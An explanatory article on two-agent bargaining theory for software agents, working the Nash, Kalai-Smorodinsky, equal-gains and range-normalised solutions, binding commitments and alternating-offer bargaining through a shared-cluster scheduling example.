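# Bargaining between artificial agents with expected-utility preferences and binding commitments

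## What do two artificial agents bargain over, and what does it mean to commit?

In a bargaining problem, two parties can both gain by acting together but disagree about how to act. Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, studies which agreement such parties reach, or ought to reach, when each cares only about its own results. The mathematician John Nash gave the subject its modern form in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He left out the particulars of a trade and kept only the numbers that measure how good each outcome is for each side. He also idealised the two sides as equally skilled and fully aware of each other's preferences.

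Economists developed this model for people and firms, but in some respects it fits software better. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, point out that a program can have a consistent attitude to risk and an explicit measure of utility. They add that a program enters an encounter with its whole strategy written in advance, which is an odd assumption to make about a person. They concede that no program has the unlimited reasoning power that game theory often assumes.

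Here, an agent is a program that chooses among options on behalf of whoever built it. Saying that it prefers one option to another means only that it would choose the first.

### Two schedulers and one cluster

Suppose two companies share a computing cluster. Software agent A schedules jobs for the first company, and software agent B schedules jobs for the second. The cluster runs a night's schedule only if both agents have signed it. Three schedules are possible. Under plan P, A's jobs use every machine. Under plan Q, A's jobs use most of the machines and B's most urgent job runs on the rest. Under plan R, B's jobs use every machine. If the agents sign nothing, the cluster stays idle until morning.

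Each of these schedules is a *joint plan*, a course of action for both agents. A joint plan may also include a lottery. For example, the agents could sign a document that reads "P with probability one half, otherwise R" and use a shared random draw to choose which schedule to run. The draw has to be shared because if each agent tossed its own coin, both might start jobs on the same machines.

A ranks P first, then Q, with R and the idle cluster tied for last. B ranks R first, then Q, with P and the idle cluster tied for last. These rankings alone do not determine how A would compare Q with a gamble on P, and the agents need to make such comparisons once lotteries are allowed.

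### From preferences to numbers

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied the standard method in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), and Nash adopted their kind of numerical utility. They started from an agent's preferences over lotteries and imposed conditions on them, which modern textbooks usually state as four axioms:

1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
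2. Transitivity: an agent that prefers L to M and M to N also prefers L to N.
3. Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good for it as M.
4. Independence: if the agent prefers L to M, it also prefers "L with probability p, otherwise N" to "M with probability p, otherwise N", for any N and any p above zero.

The numbers come from continuity. A's best outcome is P and its worst is the idle cluster. Continuity guarantees that there is some probability at which A is indifferent between getting Q for certain and a lottery that yields P with that probability and the idle cluster otherwise. Suppose that probability is 80%. If we assign 0 to the idle cluster and 10 to P, then Q must get 0.8 × 10 = 8. Every other outcome gets its number in the same way.

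Independence then lets us replace each prize in a complicated lottery with the equivalent gamble between P and the idle cluster, without changing how good the lottery is for A. This reduces the lottery to a single gamble between the two, and A prefers whichever lottery has the higher overall chance of P. That chance, times ten, is the lottery's expected number. So the agent behaves as if it maximised the expected value of a *utility function*, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected number.

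An expected-utility maximiser need not maximise expected money. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* illustrates its assumption of expected-utility maximisation with an agent that prefers a 51% chance of $100 to a sure $50. That choice follows only if the agent's utility rises roughly linearly with its dollars. An agent whose utility is the square root of its dollars takes the sure $50, because the gamble has an expected utility of 0.51 × 10 = 5.1 and the sure $50 has a utility of √50, about 7.1. This agent also satisfies the expected-utility axioms.

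The construction involved two free choices, the 0 and the 10. Had we picked 50 for the idle cluster and 1,050 for P, then Q would have come out at 850:

| A's utility | Idle cluster | Q | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scale | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Second scale | 50 | 850 | 1,050 |

The second row is the first row times 100, plus 50. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number and adding a constant is called *rescaling*. It preserves every preference over lotteries, and it is the only kind of change to the numbers that does so while keeping the expected-value rule.

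For a single agent, only ratios of utility differences have meaning. Most other comparisons in the table change from one row to the other. Q has 80% of P's number on the first scale and about 81% on the second, and the gap between the idle cluster and Q is 8 on the first scale and 800 on the second. The ratio of that gap to the gap between the idle cluster and P stays the same: (8 − 0)/(10 − 0) and (850 − 50)/(1,050 − 50) both equal 0.8. It has to, because 0.8 is the probability at which A is indifferent, which is a fact about A's choices.

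B's utilities can be set the same way. If B is indifferent between Q for certain and a lottery that yields R with probability 3/7 and the idle cluster otherwise, then assigning 0 to the idle cluster and 7 to R gives Q a utility of 3. Whether A gains more from Q, at 8, than B does, at 3, is undefined until someone adds a convention that ties the two scales together. B's designer could have written 70 for R and 30 for Q without changing any of B's choices, and B's gain would then be the larger number. One could convert both scales into money, or compare the share of its largest possible gain that each agent gets (four fifths for A, three sevenths for B). Any such convention is an assumption beyond the two agents' preferences.

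### The feasible set and the disagreement point

The example in numbers, with A's utility first in each pair:

| Outcome | What runs overnight | Utilities (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | Nothing | (0, 0) |
| P | A's jobs on every machine | (10, 0) |
| Q | A's jobs on most machines, B's urgent job on the rest | (8, 3) |
| R | B's jobs on every machine | (0, 7) |

The *feasible set* contains every pair of expected utilities that a joint plan, or a lottery over joint plans, can produce. Without lotteries, it would consist of four isolated points. A lottery that selects P with probability p and R otherwise yields 10p for A and 7(1 − p) for B. As p goes from 0 to 1, these pairs form the straight line from R to P. Any two feasible points can be connected in the same way, because a lottery between two lotteries is also a lottery. Lotteries therefore make the feasible set convex, meaning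 that it contains the whole line between any two of its points.

Lotteries also have a practical use. Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe two agents that can reach their goals in either of two ways. In the first, one role takes 6 units of effort and the other takes 3. In the second, both roles take 5, so the split is equal but the total is 10 rather than 9. If the agents choose the first way and toss a coin for the roles, each expects to spend 4.5 units, which is better for both than 5. The agents have no money with which one could compensate the other, so the coin toss takes the place of a payment.

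An outcome is *efficient* (Pareto-optimal) when no feasible outcome is better for one agent and no worse for the other. Some lotteries are inefficient. A fair coin flip between P and R, the agents' own preferred plans, gives expected utilities of (5, 3.5). A lottery that selects the compromise schedule Q with probability 7/8 and R with probability 1/8 gives (7, 3.5), so A gains two units and B loses nothing.

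With A's utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical, the feasible set is a four-sided figure with corners at (0, 0), P (10, 0), Q (8, 3) and R (0, 7). The efficient frontier slopes gently down from R to Q, where A gains two units for each unit that B gives up. It then falls steeply from Q to P, where A gains only two thirds of a unit for each unit that B loses. These rates depend on the chosen utility scales, but the corner at Q does not, because rescaling only stretches or shifts the figure and keeps its edges straight.

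The origin in this picture is the *disagreement point*, the pair of utilities that the agents get if they reach no agreement. Placing it at (0, 0) is a convention, since each utility scale can have its zero anywhere, but which outcome it represents is a matter of fact, and an analyst can get it wrong. Zlotkin and Rosenschein give an example similar to the cluster. Three agents need a resource for two, three and two units of time, but only two can use it at once. Each agent would finish without waiting if it were alone, but with all three present someone has to wait, and in the two schedules they compare, that agent waits two units. If gains are measured against what each agent would have managed alone, every schedule leaves at least one agent with a loss, so no agreement seems acceptable, all three refuse, and nobody gets the resource. But being alone was not a possible outcome of the bargaining.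 Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore measured gains against the *worth* of each agent's goal, which is the most the agent would be willing to give up to reach it. By that measure, an agent that has to wait can still gain from an agreement.

In the cluster example, every point on the frontier from P to R gives each agent at least its disagreement utility, so neither efficiency nor the option to refuse rules out any of them. A prefers points further right and B prefers points further up, so they bargain over which point to choose.

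### Binding commitments

Suppose the agents settle on the lottery above, Q with probability 7/8 and R with probability 1/8, and the draw comes up R. A expected 7 before the draw, but now none of its jobs will run that night, which is worth no more to it than an idle cluster. If A can still withhold its signature, it risks nothing by refusing and demanding another draw. If B gives in each time, they end up at Q for certain, and B gets 3 instead of the lottery's expected value of 3.5. If B foresees this, it has no reason to value the lottery at 3.5. Unless the agents can hold each other to the result, they cannot actually reach many of the points that lotteries added to the feasible set.

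A *binding commitment* closes this gap by restricting an agent's later actions in a way that the agent cannot undo and the other agent can verify. The restriction would not bind A if A could lift it after seeing the draw, and B would have no reason to rely on it without being able to check it. A third party that punishes breach, or source code that the other agent can read, might provide such a restriction.

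Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that designers build their agents to keep explicit public commitments, and that someone can monitor and, if necessary, enforce performance. Their model relies heavily on this assumption because it also treats each negotiation as isolated. An agent's conduct in one negotiation does not affect how others deal with it later, so concern for its reputation cannot make the loser of a lottery honor the result.

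### Rules of Encounter

Computer scientists studied this model well before today's language models. In *Rules of Encounter*, Rosenschein and Zlotkin (1994) worked out conventions for negotiation among computers, with agents that divide tasks by maximising the product of their utilities. They imagined something like a standards meeting, where representatives of several companies compare possible negotiation rules, choose one, and go home to build agents that follow it while serving their own company's interests.

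In the simplest version, which Zlotkin and Rosenschein call a task-oriented domain, each agent starts with a set of tasks that it could complete alone at a known cost. A deal redistributes the tasks, possibly by lottery. An agent's utility from a deal is the cost of doing its original tasks alone minus its expected cost under the deal. If the agents reach no deal, each does its own tasks and gains nothing, so the disagreement point is (0, 0).

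Take two delivery agents that must both visit the same two addresses, a round trip of length 8. One trip would serve both. If the first agent makes it with probability p, the first saves 8 − 8p and the second saves 8p. The savings add up to 8 whatever p is, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. So the agents toss a fair coin and each expects to save 4. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove the general result: whenever combining two sets of tasks never costs more than doing them separately, and the agents may use lotteries, maximising the product splits the total saving equally. (They take the agents' declared tasks at face value here, and deal with lies separately.)

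Their harder cases show how much the result depends on commitment. In one, two agents must rearrange stacks of blocks, and the best joint plan has roles that cost 2 and 6. The first agent's goal is worth 3 to it and the second agent's is worth 6. Together the goals are worth 9 and the plan costs 8, leaving one unit to share. The product-maximising deal gives the first agent the role that costs 2 with probability 7/8 and the role that costs 6 with probability 1/8, and each agent expects a gain of one half.

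If the first agent draws the expensive role, it would spend 6 on a goal worth 3, so walking away would spare it a loss of 3. The second agent breaks even in the seven cases out of eight in which it draws the expensive role. Its entire expected gain comes from the eighth case, where it spends 2 on a goal worth 6, but an uncommitted partner would leave in that case.

The restriction to two agents also matters. In *Lies in Multiagent Subadditive Task Oriented Domains*, Yagodnick and Rosenschein add to the two delivery agents a third whose errand, of length 6, is elsewhere, so sharing it saves no travel. The product rule then divides the saving of 8 equally among the three agents, giving each 2⅔. The first two together get 5⅓, although they could have had all 8 by dealing only with each other. This cannot happen with two agents, because the only alternative to a joint deal is disagreement.

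Zlotkin and Rosenschein also assume, unlike in the cluster example, that the designers can convert their agents' utilities into common units. In the delivery case the common unit is distance, so "each saves 4" describes an equal split. If one agent instead counted its savings in kilometres and the other in the value of freed time, with no agreed rate between them, the rule would still select the fair coin, because a change of unit multiplies every product by the same factor. But it would no longer be meaningful to ask whether the two agents had gained equally.

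## Which agreement does each classical solution pick?

A *bargaining solution* is a rule that takes a feasible set and a disagreement point and returns one feasible pair of utilities. It does not describe how the agents talk to each other. Four rules dominate the literature, and on the cluster they select four different points:

| Solution | What the rule does | Utilities (A, B) | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
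| Nash | Maximises the product of the two gains | (7, 3.5) | Q 7/8, R 1/8 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Gives both agents the same fraction of their largest possible gain | (35/6, 49/12), about (5.83, 4.08) | Q 35/48, R 13/48 |
| Range-normalised sum | Rescales each agent's gains to run from 0 to 1, then maximises their sum | (8, 3) | Q for certain |
| Equal gains | Gives both agents the same number of units | (14/3, 14/3), about (4.67, 4.67) | Q 7/12, R 5/12 |

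All four points lie on the flatter part of the frontier, between R and Q, where B's utility equals 7 minus half of A's. Depending on the rule, A's utility varies by up to 3⅓ units and B's by up to 1⅔. Defenders of each rule argue from axioms, which are properties that a rule should have in every bargaining problem.

### Nash's four axioms

Vazirani (2010), in *Rational Convex Programs, Their Feasibility, and the Arrow-Debreu Nash Bargaining Game*, gives the modern list of four. In two-agent form, it reads:

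1. Efficiency: the rule always selects an efficient outcome.
2. Scale invariance: rescaling one agent's utility function rescales that agent's number in the solution in the same way and changes nothing else.
3. Symmetry: if swapping the agents leaves the feasible set and the disagreement point unchanged, both agents get the same number.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the rule selects a point from a large feasible set, and that point is still available in a smaller set with the same disagreement point, the rule selects it there too.

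Nash numbered only three conditions in his paper because he built a fourth, scale invariance, into his choice of utility functions. Some textbooks add a fifth, that neither agent ends up below its disagreement utility.

A rule whose only inputs are the agents' preferences must satisfy scale invariance, because utilities have no unit. If the rule selected one lottery when A's scale ran from 0 to 10 and another when the same preferences were put on a scale from 50 to 1,050, the outcome would depend on numbers that A's designer picked freely, and A's preferences couldn't determine which lottery was right. A rule can drop the axiom only if something else, such as money or machine-hours, supplies a common unit.

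The product of gains passes this test because rescaling an agent's utility multiplies every product by the same factor. Between R and Q, when A gets x, the product is x(7 − x/2). It is largest at x = 7, which gives the agreement (7, 3.5) and a product of 24.5. The product is 24 at Q and falls to zero along the steep edge from Q to P.

At the Nash solution, neither agent's gain can rise by one per cent without the other's falling by at least one per cent, because maximising the product of the gains is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms. At (7, 3.5), for example, raising A's gain by one per cent (0.07) lowers B's by one per cent (0.035).

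Machines already use this calculation. Vazirani describes wireless base stations that divide connection time among users by maximising the sum of the logarithms of their utilities, a method that Qualcomm built into its chip sets. Engineers later let users set a minimum and changed the method to maximise the sum of the logarithms of each user's gain over that minimum. This gives the Nash solution with the minimums as the disagreement point. The old algorithm was then unstable because it divided by gains that could be close to zero or negative during the search.

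### Why only the product satisfies them

The uniqueness proof has four steps, and each can be followed on the cluster.

The first step is to rescale the utilities, dividing A's by 7 and B's by 3.5, so that the point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). P becomes (10/7, 0), Q becomes (8/7, 6/7), R becomes (0, 2), and the disagreement point stays at (0, 0).

Second, show that no feasible pair now adds up to more than 2. Suppose some pair (a, b) did. A lottery that gave (a, b) with a small probability t, and (1, 1) otherwise, would have the product

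(1 + t(a − 1)) × (1 + t(b − 1)) = 1 + t(a + b − 2) + t²(a − 1)(b − 1).

For small enough t, the middle term outweighs the last one, so the product would exceed 1, which contradicts 1 being the largest product. The argument needs lotteries because the mixed point might not be feasible without them. In the cluster, Q and R each add up to exactly 2, and P adds up to less than 2.

The third step is to enclose the feasible set in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The triangle is symmetric, so the agents must get equal numbers there, and (1, 1) is the only efficient point where they do.

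Fourth, the actual feasible set lies inside the triangle and contains (1, 1), so by independence the rule must select (1, 1) from it as well. Undoing the rescaling gives (7, 3.5). Nash enclosed the feasible set in a square; the triangle appears in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries* (de Clippel, 2009).

On the original scales, the triangle has corners at (0, 0), (14, 0) and (0, 7). The agents would face this triangle if the cluster offered an extra schedule, P\*, worth 14 to A and nothing to B. With P\* available, the symmetric agreement is a fair coin toss between P\* and R, worth (7, 3.5). The proof then removes P\*, and independence requires the agents to agree on the same utilities, which they now reach by mixing Q and R.

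The coin toss is itself a strong commitment. Nash's rule gives each prize probability one half whenever the only outcomes are a prize for one agent, a prize for the other, or nothing, whatever the prizes are. De Clippel discusses an example from the economist John Roemer in which one person can win a silver dollar and the other a Rolls-Royce. Roemer expects real bargainers to give the silver dollar a much higher probability. His expectation depends on comparing the worth of the two prizes, and the agents' preferences over lotteries contain no such comparison.

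De Clippel also objects to an assumption Nash makes before stating any axioms, that the utility picture contains everything relevant. Two risk-neutral people sharing up to four dollars in whole dollars can produce the same picture as two people with different tastes dividing four apples and four bananas. Nash's framework then assigns both pairs the same utilities, and de Clippel sees no straightforward argument for this. He recovers the Nash solution without the assumption by requiring that the agreement not depend on preferences among outcomes that are not on offer. For example, the two schedulers' attitudes to P\* should not matter if the cluster cannot run P\*.

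### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and the dispute over independence

Independence has drawn more criticism than any of Nash's other axioms. Removing P\* takes away an option that was very good for A and worthless to B. B could reasonably argue that A's position has weakened and A should accept less, but Nash's rule still gives B 3.5.

Nash defended the axiom by treating the removal as a voluntary agreement. If both agents regard (7, 3.5) as fair when P\* is available, they should be willing to promise not to use P\*, since the promise doesn't rule out the utilities they would have ended up with. (The coin toss used P\*, but Q and R produce the same utilities.) Narahari (2012), in *The Two Person Bargaining Problem*, adds that any arbitrator who maximises a fixed measure of social gain satisfies independence. B's complaint therefore amounts to denying that such a measure exists, because in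 B's view how good an outcome is for A depends partly on what A could have had.

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces independence with a monotonicity axiom and keeps the other three axioms. Under monotonicity, if the feasible set grows while the disagreement point and the ideal point stay the same, neither agent may end up with less. The ideal point pairs each agent's best utility among outcomes that leave the other no worse off than disagreement. Again, exactly one rule satisfies all four axioms.

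The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the last feasible point on the straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point. In the cluster, the ideal point is (10, 7). If each agent gets a fraction t of its ideal utility, A gets 10t and B gets 7t, and the frontier requires 7t = 7 − 5t. So t = 7/12, and the utilities are (35/6, 49/12).

The uniqueness proof uses a smaller problem inside the feasible set. After utilities are rescaled so that the ideal point is (1, 1), the selected point is (7/12, 7/12). In the smaller problem, the cluster offers only P, R and a single schedule worth 7/12 to each agent. This problem is symmetric, so symmetry and efficiency select (7/12, 7/12). The actual cluster offers more but has the same ideal point, so by monotonicity both agents must get at least 7/12. No feasible outcome gives either of them more without giving the other less, so both get exactly 7/12.

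Nash's rule violates monotonicity. Suppose the cluster at first offers P, R and a schedule S worth 5 to each agent, but not Q. Nash's rule then picks S, where the product is largest, at 25. If the operator adds Q, the rule picks (6.25, 4.17), a mixture of S and Q. B loses about 0.83 units, although the ideal point is still (10, 7) and the operator has removed no options. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves from about (5.88, 4.12) to (6.10, 4.27), so both agents gain.

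This matters to designers who expect a shared system to improve. Under Nash's rule, B's designer may have a reason to oppose adding Q. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, B's designer has no such reason as long as the addition doesn't change either agent's best outcome. But the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule makes the agreement depend on extreme outcomes that the agents may never use. For example, restoring P\* would raise A's share from 35/6 to 7 and lower B's from 49/12 to 3.5.

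### Equal gains

Kalai and Smorodinsky limited their axiom to additions that leave the ideal point unchanged because an unlimited version would contradict efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance. The unlimited version requires that no addition hurt either agent, and the cluster example is enough to prove the contradiction.

The cluster's feasible set fits inside two triangles, one with corners (0, 0), (14, 0) and (0, 7) and the other with corners (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 15). Together, scale invariance, symmetry and efficiency select the midpoint of each triangle's slanted side, which is (7, 3.5) in the first and (5, 7.5) in the second. Under unlimited monotonicity, A could therefore get at most 5 and B at most 3.5 in the cluster. But (5, 3.5) is the value of the coin flip between P and R, which is inefficient.

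One of the axioms must be dropped, and *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977) drops scale invariance. Its axioms lead to rules that keep the agents' gains in a fixed ratio. A ratio of one gives the equal-gains solution. In the cluster, solving x = 7 − x/2 gives each agent 14/3. Adding options either leaves the agreement unchanged or moves it further out along the same line, so neither agent loses.

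The equal-gains rule also gives the same answer when agents negotiate in stages. Suppose the two schedulers first bargain over P and R alone, sign a binding agreement, and then learn about Q. Under equal gains, they first get 70/17 each, about 4.12, and then another 0.55 each, for a total of 14/3 each. Under Nash's rule, they first get (5, 3.5). If that becomes the new disagreement point, the second round ends at (6, 4), whereas bargaining over all three schedules at once ends at (7, 3.5). Under Nash's rule, A would therefore want Q revealed before the first agreement is signed, and B would want it revealed afterwards.

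All of this assumes that the agents' gains can be measured in a common unit, as the delivery agents' gains could. The two schedulers have no common unit, and changing the scale of A's utility changes the equal-gains agreement even though A's preferences stay the same. A later section covers whether A's designer could benefit from this.

### The range-normalised sum

The remaining rule derives a common unit from the bargaining problem itself. It rescales each agent's utility so that the disagreement point gives 0 and the agent's best utility, its coordinate in the ideal point, becomes 1, then maximises the sum. For the cluster, the sum is x/10 + y/7. The rule picks Q, which has the maximum sum of 0.8 + 3/7, about 1.23. The Nash outcome scores 1.2, and P and R each score 1.

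This rule is also commonly called "relative utilitarianism". Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, points out that, unlike the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the rule will reduce one agent's gain whenever doing so raises the other's by more on the normalised scale. Moving from the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome to Q lowers B's utility by about 15% of B's range and raises A's by about 22% of A's range.

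Pivato proves two theorems in favour of the rule. Both assume that the feasible set is strictly convex, meaning that its frontier has no straight stretches, so the sum always has a single maximiser. A finite list of plans always produces straight stretches, even with lotteries, so the theorems do not cover the cluster, although its sum does have a single maximiser. If the cluster offered only P and R, every lottery between them would score 1, so the rule would not pick one.

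The theorem about an arbitrator concerns someone who ranks whole bargaining rules. It imposes three conditions on the ranking:

- If one rule is at least as good as another for every agent in every problem, and better in some, the arbitrator prefers it.
- The ranking of two rules stays the same when the arbitrator mixes each of them with a third rule, using the same probabilities for both. These probabilities may differ from one bargaining problem to the next.
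- The arbitrator is indifferent between all the dictatorships, where a dictatorship always gives one agent its best outcome and leaves the others at disagreement.

Under these conditions, an arbitrator ranks no rule above the range-normalised sum, even if the ranking leaves some pairs of rules incomparable. Every other rule ranks below another in at least one such incomplete ranking.

On the cluster, A's dictatorship yields P and B's yields R, so the arbitrator is indifferent between P, R and a coin toss between them, which is worth (5, 3.5). Both agents prefer the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome to that coin toss, so the arbitrator ranks it above R. This outcome is a lottery that gives Q with probability 35/48 and R with probability 13/48. Since the arbitrator ranks this mixture of Q and R above R, it must rank Q above the mixture. The Nash outcome also mixes Q with R, so the arbitrator ranks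 it below Q for the same reason.

The theorem depends mostly on the dictatorship condition, which implicitly compares the agents' utilities by counting A's move from the idle cluster to P as much as B's move from the idle cluster to R. Pivato considers this reasonable for a neutral arbitrator but unrealistic for the bargainers, who tend to object less to their own dictatorship than to anyone else's. The theorem might therefore persuade a standards committee, but it gives B's designer no reason to accept Q.

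Pivato's other theorem is relevant to the bargainers. It concerns an agent that must choose a rule now for a long series of future bargaining problems, with an equal chance of occupying either position each time. With no restriction on the rule, the agent would do best by maximising the plain sum of utilities, since its average payoff is half the total. If the rule must be scale-invariant, it does best by maximising the range-normalised sum.

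The result depends on how the future problems arise. Pivato assumes that chance first draws a normalised problem, in which both agents' gains run from 0 to 1, and then independently draws the stakes for each position, with the same average for both. A scale-invariant rule gives each position its normalised gain times its stakes. Because the stakes are independent of the normalised problem and equal on average, the agent's expected payoff is a constant plus a multiple of the expected sum of the normalised gains. The agent therefore does best by maximising that sum in every problem.

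If problems of certain shapes tend to have larger stakes, the independence assumption fails. Pivato notes that the best rule is then a weighted sum whose weights depend on the shape. He adds that an agent will often prefer a different rule once it knows which problem it faces, so the theorem requires irrevocable commitments made in advance. It also assumes that the rule operates on the agents' true utility functions.

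### How Nash's solution combines equality and the sum

On the cluster's original scales, the equal-gains solution selects (14/3, 14/3), while maximizing the plain sum of utilities selects Q, where the total is 11.

Halving A's scale moves P to (5, 0) and Q to (4, 3), and leaves R at (0, 7). Equal gains now selects (3.5, 3.5), which on A's original scale is the Nash outcome, (7, 3.5). The coordinates add up to 7 at every point on the line from R to Q, and to only 5 at P, so the Nash outcome also maximises the plain sum, but it ties with every other point on that line.

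In every two-agent problem where both can gain, the Nash solution is the only outcome that gives equal gains and maximises their sum on some pair of scales. The uniqueness proof rescaled the Nash outcome to (1, 1), where the gains are equal and no feasible pair has a larger sum. Conversely, suppose that on some pair of scales an outcome gives each agent a gain of g and maximises the sum. Then any feasible pair of non-negative gains has a sum of at most 2g, and therefore a product of at most g², so this outcome also maximises the product. Rescaling does not change which outcome has the largest product, so this outcome is the Nash solution on every scale.

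So the Nash solution is the only agreement that can both split the gains equally and maximize their total on the same pair of utility scales. This is attractive, but it does not show that those scales measure what the gains are worth to the agents. Finding the scales requires knowing the Nash outcome, and they change when the feasible set changes. The next section covers what happens when agents fix the weights in advance instead.

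### What happens when the agents simply take turns making offers?

Axioms describe a good rule but do not explain why self-interested agents would arrive at its outcome. Nash wanted such an explanation as well as axioms. The Nash program is economists' name for the attempt to derive cooperative solutions from the moves of independent players. Its best-known success begins with Ariel Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), in which two players take turns proposing how to divide something until one accepts. Each player would rather have the same share sooner, and neither can make a threat it would not want to carry out when the time came. Rubinstein found that rational players have only one way to play this game, and that they agree at once.

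Suppose the two schedulers negotiate like this. After each rejected offer there is a 10% risk that the connection fails for good and the cluster stays idle. When A proposes, it offers B just enough to make B indifferent between accepting and waiting to make its own proposal, which is 0.9 times what B would get from that proposal. B does the same when it proposes. Solving the two conditions along the frontier gives:

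| Who proposes | Utilities (A, B) | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|
| A | (7.37, 3.32) | 24.4 |
| B | (6.63, 3.68) | 24.4 |

The products are equal because A's proposal, compared with B's, multiplies B's gain by 0.9 and divides A's gain by 0.9. As the risk of breakdown shrinks, the two proposals move toward each other along the frontier with their products still equal, so they converge on the point with the largest product. With a 1% risk, A proposes about (7.04, 3.48). In the limit both agents propose (7, 3.5), and it no longer matters who proposes first.

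Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky worked out the general connection in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (1986) and showed that it depends on why the agents are in a hurry to agree. If the agents fear a breakdown, the relevant utilities describe their attitudes to risk, and the disagreement point is what they get after a breakdown. If they are impatient, the relevant utilities describe how each agent trades a better agreement against an earlier one, and the disagreement point is what they get while they keep disagreeing. An analyst who combines the utilities from one case with the disagreement point from the other may predict the wrong agreement.

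The limit maximises the unweighted product only if the agents are also equally patient. If A's payoffs lose value twice as fast as B's, it maximises a weighted product in which B's gain is squared. The outcome is then (14/3, 14/3), which coincidentally is also the equal-gains outcome. Software agents may differ in patience far more than people do. For example, one scheduler may have a job due at midnight while the other could wait for weeks. The model also assumes that each agent knows the other's utilities and expects the other to reason just as carefully. It therefore supports Nash's solution for well-matched agents that can exchange offers quickly, and a weighted version for the rest.

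### What if the agents cannot use lotteries?

Many negotiation programs choose from a finite list of offers and have no shared random draw. For the cluster without lotteries, all four rules select Q if they choose the nearest available compromise, but they agree only because the list is so short. For the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, de Clippel's formula maximises the smaller of the two fractions, so it gives an answer even when no offer makes them equal.

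If Q is missing as well, P, R and the idle cluster all have a Nash product of zero, so Nash's rule cannot rank either schedule above leaving the cluster idle. Symmetry can also be impossible to satisfy with a single agreement. If the only two agreements are worth (6, 3) and (3, 6), no efficient agreement treats the agents alike, so any rule that must select exactly one agreement will favour one agent.

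If agents cannot randomize, the agreement with the highest product of utilities may also fail to maximize any weighted sum with positive weights. Suppose the only possible agreements are worth (10, 1), (1, 10) and (4, 4). The agreement worth (4, 4) has the highest product, 16 compared with 10 for the others, but one of the others always has a higher weighted sum. A coin toss between those two would give each agent an expected utility of 5.5, so (4, 4) is efficient only because the agents cannot toss a coin.

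Economists have extended Nash's axioms to feasible sets with gaps or dents, but de Clippel argues that the meaning of "utility" then becomes less clear. If the agents never face lotteries, their choices don't determine their utility numbers, so an analyst has to justify the numbers some other way. De Clippel adds that even when the Nash product selects a fully efficient outcome, a lottery may be a better compromise. If agents can commit to a shared random draw, adding one to the protocol may be easier than extending the theory to sets with gaps or dents.

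### What if only rankings or directions are known?

A mediator may know how each agent ranks the outcomes without knowing its preferences over gambles. A's ranking puts Q between P and the idle cluster, which is compatible with any utility for Q between 0 and 10. A rule that uses only rankings must give the same result when A's utilities change but their order doesn't.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1969 that, for two agents, no rule of this kind can select a single efficient point from the utility picture and always leave both agents better off than disagreement. De Clippel gives a short proof of a closely related theorem. Suppose the frontier is the straight line on which the two utilities add up to 1. Replace A's utility x by 2x/(1 + x) and B's utility y by y/(2 − y). Each change preserves the order of that agent's utilities. A point (x, 1 − x) on the frontier moves to (2x/(1 + x), (1 − x)/(1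 + x)), whose coordinates also add up to 1. The picture as a whole is unchanged, so the rule must select the same pair of numbers as before. But every point on the frontier except the two ends has moved; the midpoint (1/2, 1/2), for example, is now at (2/3, 1/3). Only the ends are consistent choices, and at either end one agent gains nothing.

Nash's solution avoids this problem because it uses each agent's preferences over lotteries, not just its ranking of sure outcomes. Those preferences rule out stretching the utility function from x to 2x/(1 + x), since an agent that maximised the expected value of 2x/(1 + x) would accept different gambles from one that maximised the expected value of x.

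Another approach is to use information other than the agents' utilities. Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, study a mediator that can ask each agent only which direction it would most like to move the current proposal. They prove that no algorithm with only this information can find the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in every problem.

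In the example, two agents must agree on a number between 0 and 1. The first wants 0 and has a cost equal to the square of the number. The second wants 1 and has a cost equal to the square of the distance from 1. If failing to agree gives each agent a cost of 1, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both select 1/2. If the first agent's cost is instead the fourth power of the number, it still always wants to move towards 0, so the mediator receives the same answers. But the Nash solution is now about 0.60 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution about 0.62.

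Gupta and colleagues weight each agent's direction by the distance between the current proposal and that agent's favourite, then add the two directions. Without the weights, the directions would cancel out everywhere and the proposal would stay where it started. In the example, the method leads to 1/2 for both versions of the costs. They prove that its answers are symmetric, do not change under any smooth order-preserving change to the costs, and meet the standard first-order condition for efficiency. The method is certain to converge if the costs are smooth and strongly convex, which roughly means that they curve upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount.

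In one experiment, ten simulated agents had to choose positions in a plane. Squaring the costs of half the agents while keeping their signs shifted the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions heavily in favour of those agents but left the direction-based outcome balanced. In another experiment, the mediator estimated the directions for ten investors from yes-or-no comparisons between portfolios. The estimates became more accurate with more questions and less accurate with more stocks.

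The method now compares distances between proposals instead of utilities, and these distances depend on how the proposals are described. If the agents in the one-number example negotiated over the square of the number, their favourites would still be 0 and 1, but the method would settle on a square of 1/2, which makes the number about 0.71. Metres are a natural choice when the proposals are positions in a plane, but for P, Q and R the designers would first have to agree on how far apart two schedules are.

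## Can the agents simply maximise a weighted sum of their utilities?

The two companies could replace both schedulers with one that multiplies A's and B's utilities by agreed weights and runs the schedule with the highest total. The program would be simple, and the companies would have to bargain over only two numbers.

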